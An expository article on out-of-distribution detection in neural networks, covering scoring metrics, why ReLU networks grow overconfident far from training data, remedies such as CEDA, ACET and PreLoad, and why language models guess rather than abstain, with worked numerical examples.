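# Out-of-distribution inputs in neural networks: detecting what a network does not recognise and falling back on retrieval

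## What an unrecognised input is and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing, while a machine-learning system is in use, that an input differs from the data the system learned from. The task exists because a neural network produces an output for any input of the right size, even a photograph of something that appears nowhere in its training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. A year earlier, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a method that most later work still follows. The method computes one number from the network's response and treats the input as suspect if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

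### A classifier with no way to decline

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has only two possible outputs, so it labels a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that the features the classifier learns are also a problem. Training favours features that distinguish cats from dogs, and if an aeroplane happens to share some of them, the classifier may label it with high confidence.

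The arithmetic is easier to see with a third class, rabbit. The network receives an image as a grid of pixel values, which successive layers transform into *features*, the values in the last layer before the output. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, few of which have a plain meaning. This example uses two, one that responds to pointed ears and one that responds to a long muzzle. For each class, the output layer multiplies the features by that class's weights and adds the results to get a raw score, the *logit*. If the weights are (2, 0) for cat, (0, 2) for dog and (0.5, −2) for rabbit, a photograph of a cat with features (2, 0.5) gets logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit.

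The *softmax* function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the output is 93.6% cat, 4.7% dog and 1.7% rabbit.

Suppose the aeroplane barely excites either feature, at (0.4, 0.1). The logits are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and softmax gives 50.0% cat, 27.5% dog and 22.5% rabbit. The label is still "cat", but this is a *subthreshold response*: no feature or logit comes near the level that a real cat produces, and a detector could use that. A different aeroplane, with a sharp triangular tail fin, might give features of (2, 0.5). Everything computed from those features, including the 93.6%, would then match the cat exactly.

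Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. For example, logits of (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) produce identical probabilities. A weak response can therefore look as confident as a strong one.

### Semantic and covariate shift

An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different one. "Distribution" here means the joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, which covers which animals appear, how often, in what light and through what lens. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when the cat classifier receives a cartoon of a cat. Under *semantic shift*, inputs belong to new classes, as with the aeroplane, so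 no label on the list is right. Semantic shift always involves some change in X too.

Semantic shift varies in degree. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is *near-OOD* because it closely resembles the training classes, and a brick wall is *far-OOD*. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard benchmark suite, which makes the same division. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, from aeroplanes to trucks), the near-OOD images come from two other collections of everyday objects, and the far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is too varied to divide by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD is therefore the harder group on ImageNet partly because it was defined that way.

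They also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that share of the new distribution but a vanishing share of the training distribution. Cars are OOD for an animal dataset because a car and its label have zero probability there. Read literally, the definition also covers blurred photographs of dogs if every training photograph was sharp. But the same paper counts a blurred dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the labels. In practice, then, the list of labels determines what counts as OOD, and most published detection results count only semantic shift, although the term in its broad sense also covers changes such as blur.

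That choice makes sense because a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars would not set aside a blurred dog as unknown. Flagging the blurred dog may well discard a correct answer, which is not a risk with the aeroplane because it has no correct answer. Li and colleagues also argue that engineers build networks and choose training data so that the output stays the same when an object moves across the frame or the picture gets noisy. A detector that uses the same output to find covariate shift works against that design.

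The rule has exceptions. Yang and colleagues list medical image classification, privacy-sensitive uses and game-playing agents that cannot transfer to another environment as cases where a system should refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. But Li's group gives images from a different hospital as an example of a shift that a model should handle. Both positions are reasonable, and which one fits a clinic depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a referral, and on whether anyone has measured the model's accuracy on the second hospital's scans.

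### The decision rule, and two ways to grade it

A detector computes a *detection score* S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. In the convention of Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a high score means familiar:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise flag it}$$

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. An engineer can set the threshold λ without OOD data by scoring held-out ID inputs and putting λ just low enough to accept 95% of them.

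Ten invented scores show how researchers grade such a detector. Five belong to cats and dogs and five to other things.

| Score | Image | Type | OOD images it outranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | cat on a sofa | ID | 5 |
| 0.90 | dog on a beach | ID | 5 |
| 0.87 | fox | OOD | |
| 0.84 | dog, close up | ID | 4 |
| 0.71 | cat in dim light | ID | 4 |
| 0.52 | wolf | OOD | |
| 0.40 | dog behind a fence | ID | 3 |
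| 0.33 | aeroplane | OOD | |
| 0.21 | bus | OOD | |
| 0.10 | brick wall | OOD | |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the fraction of pairs in which the ID input scores higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest a rough scale, which they call debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, and below 60% a failure.

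*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID images, the detector has to accept all of them, since four would be only 80%. The threshold therefore drops to 0.40 to include the dog behind the fence. The fox and the wolf are also accepted at that threshold, so two of the five OOD images pass and the FPR@95 is 40%.

This second measure depends heavily on the few ID inputs that the network handles worst. If the dog behind the fence had scored 0.15, the AUROC would fall only to 0.76, but the threshold would have to drop to 0.15 to accept the dog. Everything except the brick wall would then pass, and FPR@95 would double to 80%.

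Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison intact. FPR@95 can change, so figures from different papers should be compared only after checking which class each paper treats as positive. The definition above matches the one in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), where ID inputs are the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, and FPR@95 then means the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the ten images above, catching the fox means flagging every image that scores 0.87 or less. That includes three of the five cats and dogs, so FPR@95 is 60%, compared with 40% under the earlier definition.

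Neither number measures how often a flag will be correct in use, because that depends on how common OOD inputs are. For example, a detector's threshold might be set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 60% of OOD inputs. In a stream of 1,000 images, 10 of them OOD, it would flag about 50 ID images and 6 OOD images, so roughly one flag in nine would be correct. If half the images were OOD, more than nine flags in ten would be correct. Krumpl and colleagues treat the OOD share as unknown in their description of the problem, which is realistic because few operators can say in advance how many of their inputs will be OOD.

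A detector's measured performance also depends on which inputs count as ID. On the near-OOD test for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 76.0% when the largest softmax probability is the detection score. When they added corrupted, restyled and resampled photographs of the known classes to the ID side, the AUROC fell to 60.8% with the same network and score. The detector was mistaking changes in appearance for changes in class, which did not show up when the ID test set contained only clean photographs.

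### Outliers and mistakes

Outlier detection looks for members of a dataset that do not fit with the rest. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to a 1969 definition of samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and criticise the definition for not quantifying "markedly". All the observations are available at once and the majority defines what is normal, so the method suits tasks such as cleaning a dataset before training. An OOD detector instead judges each new input against training data fixed beforehand. The two methods can disagree about the same picture. A hairless cat is an outlier among cats, but its picture may come from the same distribution as the training set, and "cat" is the correct label.

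Open-set recognition is nearly a synonym for OOD detection. Yang and colleagues hold that the two address the same problem but test it differently. Open-set papers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD papers bring in other datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a later survey, distinguishes the two and reserves the term open-set recognition for detecting new classes within the same domain.

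Predicting whether an answer is wrong is a different problem from OOD detection, and Hendrycks and Gimpel separated the two from the outset. A classifier can mislabel an ordinary dog. It can also be uncertain between two labels because a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, which is ambiguity rather than a change of distribution. Krumpl and colleagues compared detectors on both tasks, using 56 networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet in different ways. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of about 90% for separating ID from OOD images but only 50.0%, which is chance level, for separating right from wrong answers. The largest softmax probability reached 84.75% at spotting wrong answers, but this sensitivity to errors also affected its OOD detection, where its AUROC fell from 90.7% with correctly classified ID images to 67.7%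 with misclassified ones. A low softmax probability can therefore mean an OOD input or a likely error on an ID input, and a flag based on it doesn't distinguish the two.

### What to do with a flag, and what "unfamiliar" means for text

After scoring an input, a system can take one of three actions. It can *answer*, returning the network's output as usual. It can *abstain*, declining the input or passing it on; Yang and colleagues give the examples of a food classifier that rejects a user's selfie and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver. Or it can *retrieve*, fetching passages or records from an external store, such as a search index or a database, and giving them to the model with the input. The model can then use this material to answer instead of relying only on *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can recall from its weights.

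Retrieval does little for the cat-and-dog classifier. A database might identify the aeroplane, but the classifier would still have no label for it. A language model can use a retrieved passage because it produces text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The lack of a fixed list also makes "out-of-distribution" hard to define. When the training set is most of the public web, almost any English question resembles something in it, but the fact needed to answer the question may be missing.

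A model may have been trained on the only three web pages that mention a certain nineteenth-century organ builder. A question about him would then be in-distribution by the definition above, but three pages may be too few for the model to recall his birthplace. The obvious remedy is to look him up.

The weights contain no information about events after the training cutoff (the date at which the developer stopped collecting text), but a question about such an event can still look ordinary. "Who is the mayor of Lyon?" may appear many times in the training data, with an answer that was correct until the last election. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar wording would not flag this question. The reason to retrieve is that the question asks for a kind of fact that changes with time.

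When a query asks about an invented name, such as a theorem credited to two mathematicians who never lived, there is no fact to find. The system should abstain or reply that it can find no such theorem. Retrieval can still help, because an empty search is some evidence that the theorem does not exist, though a real theorem could also be missing from the store.

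## Why networks answer confidently when an input is new

Softmax splits a total of 100% among the classes on a network's list, with no share for "none of these". A cat-and-dog classifier is therefore at least 50% confident in its answer for every input, including a blank image. With three classes, the minimum is a third.

If a network is trained to label cats and dogs, its softmax probabilities make sense when the input is a cat or a dog. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that Bayesian decision theory supports using softmax to turn logits into the estimated probability of each label given the input. This applies when the network is trained with the usual *cross-entropy* loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. But the estimate assumes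 that one of the labels is correct. When the input is an aeroplane, both labels are wrong, and "94% cat" only measures how strongly the network favours cat over dog.

An engineer can add a "none of these" class, but the pictures used to train it can cover only a small part of what the network might receive. If those pictures are all of furniture, whether the new class's logit rises for an aeroplane depends on how the network extrapolates.

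### Along a ray away from the data

Hein's group proved that in a large family of networks, the logits move further and further apart as an input moves away from the training data. Softmax therefore gives one class a high probability, which it would not do if the logits were nearly equal.

The networks in this family are built from *ReLU* units (rectified linear units), which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between passing and zeroing, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits are an *affine* function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. The inputs at which units switch divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. A function of this kind is called *piecewise affine*, and networks that also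 have convolutions, residual connections or pooling still compute one.

Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number t, so that tx moves outward along a ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one where it stays for good. From there on, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. This is a straight line in t, and the class with the steepest line pulls away from every other class at a constant rate. The confidence in that class is

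$$p_k(tx) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as t grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

Suppose a network has two classes, and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 0.8t, where t is how far the input has moved in a fixed direction. The confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8t)), which is 0.69 at t = 1, 0.98 at t = 5 and 0.9997 at t = 10. The confidence rises because the cat logit happens to grow faster than the dog logit in that direction, even though the input has not become more like a cat.

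The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows, because the scores of two classes with the same row would always differ by the same amount there. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, though they know of no way to enforce it or rule it out. The result holds for "almost any" x rather than every x, because two classes tie for the steepest line in a few exceptional directions. It also requires that the input can grow without limit.

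Softening the softmax, commonly by dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, doesn't help. A temperature of 10 reduces the gap from 0.8t to 0.08t, so the confidence reaches 0.9997 at t = 100 instead of t = 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because these inputs have the highest confidence.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein's group described getting a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

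### What changes when inputs are images

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and cannot be scaled up without limit, but networks still give high confidence to many meaningless images within that range. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that brought the network to 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (its hundred-class relative) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then set every pixel value above 1 back to 1, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at their maximum, so a typical image is almost white with darker specks.

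### Training for low confidence, and an extra class that grows faster

One remedy is to train the network to be unsure about noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images z and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_k \log p_k(z)$$

Here y is the correct label of the real image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when every class gets the same probability. This method is called CEDA. A stricter version, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence and applies the penalty to that one. The table gives the average top softmax probability, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

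| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

ACET did not reduce accuracy; the test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training. But confidence on CIFAR-100 objects and classrooms hardly changed, so training on noise did little for the images a deployed classifier is more likely to receive. The theorem also still holds, because the networks are still ReLU networks. ACET raised the median scaling factor on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

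Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the output layer instead. Their method, PreLoad, adds a "none of these" class whose logit uses the squares of the features g:

$$z_{\text{none}} = \sum_i w_i\, g_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so a "none" logit that grows with their square eventually overtakes them. Suppose a single feature t gives logits of 0.8t for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 0.05t² − 3 for "none". At t = 10, the "cat" logit is 8 and the "none" logit is 2, so "cat" has a probability of 99.7%. At t = 20, the logits are 16 and 17, and "none" leads with 73%. At t = 30, they are 24 and 42, and the probability of "cat" is close to zero.

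The paper proves that, with this class added, confidence in a known class cannot tend to 1 far from the data, whatever the rest of the network is. Confidence could still tend to 0.99. A stronger result holds for ReLU networks under a condition on identical rows like the one above. The "none" class becomes the most probable one far enough from the data in almost every direction.

The experiments agree with the theory. On noise scaled up 10,000 times, standard networks for five datasets had an FPR@95 between 99.4% and 100%, while PreLoad had 0% on all five. An ordinary "none" class without the squares was erratic. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 20% over five runs with an error bar of 20 points, which would result if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none.

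On realistic images, though, the squares made little difference. For CIFAR-10, the FPR@95 was 51.1% for the standard network, 6.0% for PreLoad and 5.7% for the ordinary "none" class. Most of the improvement over the standard network probably came from the 300,000 auxiliary images that both extra-class methods trained on.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed spread for each input, stops the logits from growing without limit and doesn't need an extra class. Rashid and colleagues point out that everything after such a layer stays within fixed limits, including the logits. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough. However, a network with limited logits can still be very confident. With two classes, a gap of 8 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.9997.

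### Why a language model gains by guessing

Most large language models contain normalisation layers and can write "I don't know", which the cat-and-dog classifier cannot, so their invented answers need another explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for one in how developers train and grade the models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

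Part of the cause is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not memorised. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities are calibrated (roughly, they match how often things occur in the text), its error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the fraction of a sample made up of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

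The theorem still allows a model that never invents anything. A lookup table that outputs "I don't know" for everything outside it is one example, but its probabilities do not match the text. The result is also more about rare facts, such as the organ builder's birthplace, than about OOD inputs. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, calls it well established that the rarer a concept is in pretraining data, the more likely a model is to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues do list OOD prompts as a further source of error, giving the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

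After pretraining, developers adjust a model further and compare it with others on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so "I don't know" is a much better reply.

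Penalising wrong answers can change which model ranks higher on a test. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right, and scores 64. With the 3-point penalty, the guesser loses 108 points for its 36 errors and scores −44, while the other model still scores 60.

A penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. A penalty of 3 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for that threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair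 answer that contains invented facts.

Human ratings can also encourage confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score confident answers higher. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which gives some support to the idea that later training damages calibration.

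It is unclear how much of the problem is due to grading. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The arithmetic shows which reply scores higher, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape a finished model. In its 2025 summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, so a developer can evidently make progress while most benchmarks still reward guessing. Refusal rates also differ between models.

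### Drift towards a constant guess

If confidence always rose with unfamiliarity, the largest softmax probability would be useless as a detection score. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel found it lower, on the whole, for OOD images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that this is one case of a broader pattern. As inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards the best guess that a network could make without looking at the input at all:

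$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here L is the training loss and the y_i are the N training labels. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant is the frequency of each label, so it is 50% cat and 50% dog if the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. For a network that estimates people's ages, the constant guess is the average age.

The study covered eight datasets, three loss functions, several convolutional image networks and one small text transformer. The shifted test inputs included noisy or blurred images, sketches of objects known from photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and reviews by other Amazon customers. To measure how far a test set had shifted, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. The "OOD score" was the average probability the classifier assigned to the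 correct source, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). They compared this score with the distance between the network's predictions and the constant guess. The network's predictions were closer to the constant guess on test sets with higher scores, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift.

Networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty predicted more uncertainty as the shift increased, as the constant-guess account requires. This counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller, because smaller outputs would mean less predicted uncertainty. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift toward a constant guess to weak feature responses in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the *biases*, the constants that a network adds whatever the input is.

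The study tested only covariate shifts, in which the correct label is always one of the network's classes, so it does not directly test a case such as a cat-and-dog classifier shown an aeroplane. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the shifted examples that the network misclassified. Krumpl and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have lower softmax probabilities even on familiar data, so this selection alone could produce some of the drift. The drift can also stop far short of the constant. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so its constant is 10%, but the ordinary network in the table above averaged 82.5% confidence on noise.

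Kang's group also reports exceptions. When an attacker altered images to mislead a digit classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. An age-estimation network's predictions moved toward the constant, as expected, when faces were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### How both findings can hold

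The ReLU theorem covers inputs multiplied without limit, while the drift appears when an input's content or style changes but its values stay in their normal range. Both changes move the input away from the training data, and one network can show both effects.

The mathematical part of Kang's paper covers ReLU networks without biases, on inputs of limited size. In such a network, multiplying the input by t multiplies every logit by t. Suppose a crude sketch of a cat gets such a weak response that the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by only 0.08, for a confidence of 52%. Multiplying every pixel value by 100 raises the gap to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%. An unfamiliar pattern can weaken the response at ordinary brightness, but enough scaling still makes the network confident unless the top logits are exactly tied.

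Which result matters more in practice depends on the inputs. Pixel values have a maximum, so photographs cannot be scaled like this, and the drift is the better guide to them, with the exceptions above. A classifier that reads sensor values or sums of money has no such limit unless someone builds one in, and a misplaced decimal point can move an input far along a ray.

### When the constant guess is safe

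Drifting to a constant prediction is useful if that prediction leads to a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a system earns 1 point for the right class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, the average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for naming any one class and 0 for abstaining. If the network falls back on these averages, the system will therefore abstain.

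On four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images shifted further from the training data. An ordinary classifier given the same task almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the images became less familiar. Its performance was also fairly close to that of a comparison system calibrated on the shifted data.

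The constant guess can be dangerous when labels are unbalanced. If 99% of the scans used to train a screening network were healthy, its constant guess is "99% healthy". The network could then call a scan from an unfamiliar machine healthy with very high confidence, and a detector based on the largest softmax probability would accept the scan as familiar. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly points out that a plausible mid-range numerical prediction arouses less suspicion than one that is wildly too large.

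Language models show a similar drift, and developers have some control over what they output as inputs become less familiar. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) tests this on Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. In one experiment, copies of the model learned to answer multiple-choice questions from examples that differed only in how the unfamiliar questions were labelled. As test questions became less familiar, one copy's answers spread evenly over the four options, while another's settled on an even split between B and C. Each pattern matched the labels on that copy's unfamiliar training examples. In another experiment, where the copies learned from rewards instead, one reward function led to random guesses on unfamiliar questions and another led to abstentions.

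## Detectors that flag an input because the network responds weakly

Kang and colleagues attributed the drift towards a constant guess to weak feature responses in a network's later layers. A detector can measure the strength of these responses directly. Some neural networks in the 1980s already did this when deciding whether an input belonged to a stored category.

These networks came out of *adaptive resonance theory* (ART), which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976 as a theory of how people process information. *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986) describes a network that sorts unlabelled inputs into categories. It compares each input with a stored category, rejects that category if the match is too poor, and creates a new one if it has rejected every stored category.

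### Matching an input to a stored category

ART 1, the version for binary inputs, takes a list of yes-or-no features x. Each category j has a template w_j, which is a list of the same kind. The rules that Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, give for choosing a category and testing it come down to two fractions:

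$$T_j = \frac{L\,|x \cap w_j|}{L - 1 + |w_j|}, \qquad M_j = \frac{|x \cap w_j|}{|x|}$$

The vertical bars count the features present, x ∩ w_j contains the features that the input and the template share, and L is a constant above 1. The network tries the category with the highest activation T first. It accepts that category if the match M is at least the *vigilance parameter* ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise it suppresses the category and tries the next.

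Suppose the network has 20 features and two categories. The cat template contains fur, whiskers, pointed ears and a tail, and the dog template contains fur, a long muzzle and a tail. The input is an aeroplane, with a tail, wings, wheels and windows. With L = 2 and a vigilance of 0.7, the search runs like this:

| Category tried | Activation T | Shared features | Match M | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
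| Dog | 0.50 | tail | 0.25 | rejected |
| Cat | 0.40 | tail | 0.25 | rejected |
| Blank | 0.38 | all four | 1.00 | accepted |

The blank category's template starts with all 20 features, so it fully matches any input. After the network assigns the aeroplane to this category, the template keeps only the aeroplane's features, and the network has a third category.

A cat with its ears out of view shows fur, whiskers, a tail and a collar. Three of these four features are in the cat template, so the match is 0.75 and the network accepts the label, dropping pointed ears from the template as it learns. At a vigilance of 0.8, it would have created a new category for this cat. Higher vigilance produces more categories, each narrower, and Brito da Silva and colleagues note that an engineer has to choose the vigilance instead of the number of categories. An overview by Carpenter and Grossberg (1993)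 describes a supervised variant that raises its vigilance after a wrong prediction by just enough to start a new search.

A drop in activity triggers a rejection. In the 1986 design, the input excites a separate circuit, the *orienting subsystem*, while the active feature nodes inhibit it. When the network compares the input with a template, only the nodes that both support stay above threshold. For the aeroplane and the dog template, that leaves one active node out of four. With less inhibition, the orienting subsystem fires and the network drops the category.

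M divides by the number of features in the input, so the same mismatch lowers M less in a more complex pattern. If one feature is missing from the template, M is 0.67 for an input with three features and 0.97 for an input with 31.

Because of the division, wings and wheels also lower the match, even though neither template includes them. They can do so because someone put them on the feature list beforehand. A modern classifier has to learn its features from the training set, and it is unlikely to learn one for wings from photographs of cats and dogs.

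### Softmax, logit, energy and norm

Four simple scores measure how strongly a classifier responds. In these formulas, z_k is the logit of class k and g_i is the value of feature i:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k$$

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad S_{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The energy of an input is −log Σe^{z_k}. Detectors reverse its sign so that a high score means a familiar input, as with the other three scores. The table compares the scores that depend only on logits.

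| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3 | 3.0 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.50 | 10 | 10.7 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 0.33 | 3 | 4.1 |

Only the maximum logit and the energy score reflect the weaker response in the second row. A simple identity shows how softmax loses the overall level:

$$\log S_{\text{softmax}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

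When every logit falls by 7, both terms on the right fall by 7 and their difference stays the same. The third row could be a photograph of a cat beside a dog. Its softmax maximum is only 0.50, although the response is strong and nothing in the picture is new.

Training does not fix the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. So it isn't obvious that a maximum logit of 3 means anything. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) explain in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* why it does in their networks. They started training from small weights and applied *weight decay*, which keeps pulling weights towards zero. As a result, each feature's output weights added up to almost zero across the classes.

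The logits in such a network therefore also have nearly the same average for every image, so the pair (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6), with averages of 4.3 and −2.7, would hardly ever occur. With only two classes, the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability would put all inputs in almost the same order. With more classes, they can still rank inputs differently. For example, logits of (6, 5, −11) give a maximum softmax probability of 0.73 and logits of (2, −1, −1) give 0.91, so softmax ranks the input with the weaker response as more familiar. This gives the maximum logit a real advantage, but probably a smaller one than the first pair suggests.

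The feature norm ignores the classes. In the earlier example of a cat, dog and rabbit classifier, the cat with features (2, 0.5) has a norm of 2.06. A fox has pointed ears and a long muzzle, so its features might be (1.5, 1.5), with a norm of 2.12. By this measure, the fox is more familiar than the cat. But its highest logit is 3, compared with 4 for the cat, because none of the three classes has both features.

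Results for a feature-norm detector are just as uneven. *CORES* (Tang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested one that computes the norm at a selected block of layers. For a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR@95 on five OOD datasets was 25.1%, compared with 54.0% for the maximum softmax probability. But when the ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100, the detector wrongly accepted 22.8% of house numbers and 96.7% of one set of resized scene photographs, while the softmax score accepted 82.5% of those scenes. A cluttered scene probably activates many features moderately, which produces a large norm even though the scene doesn't resemble any class.

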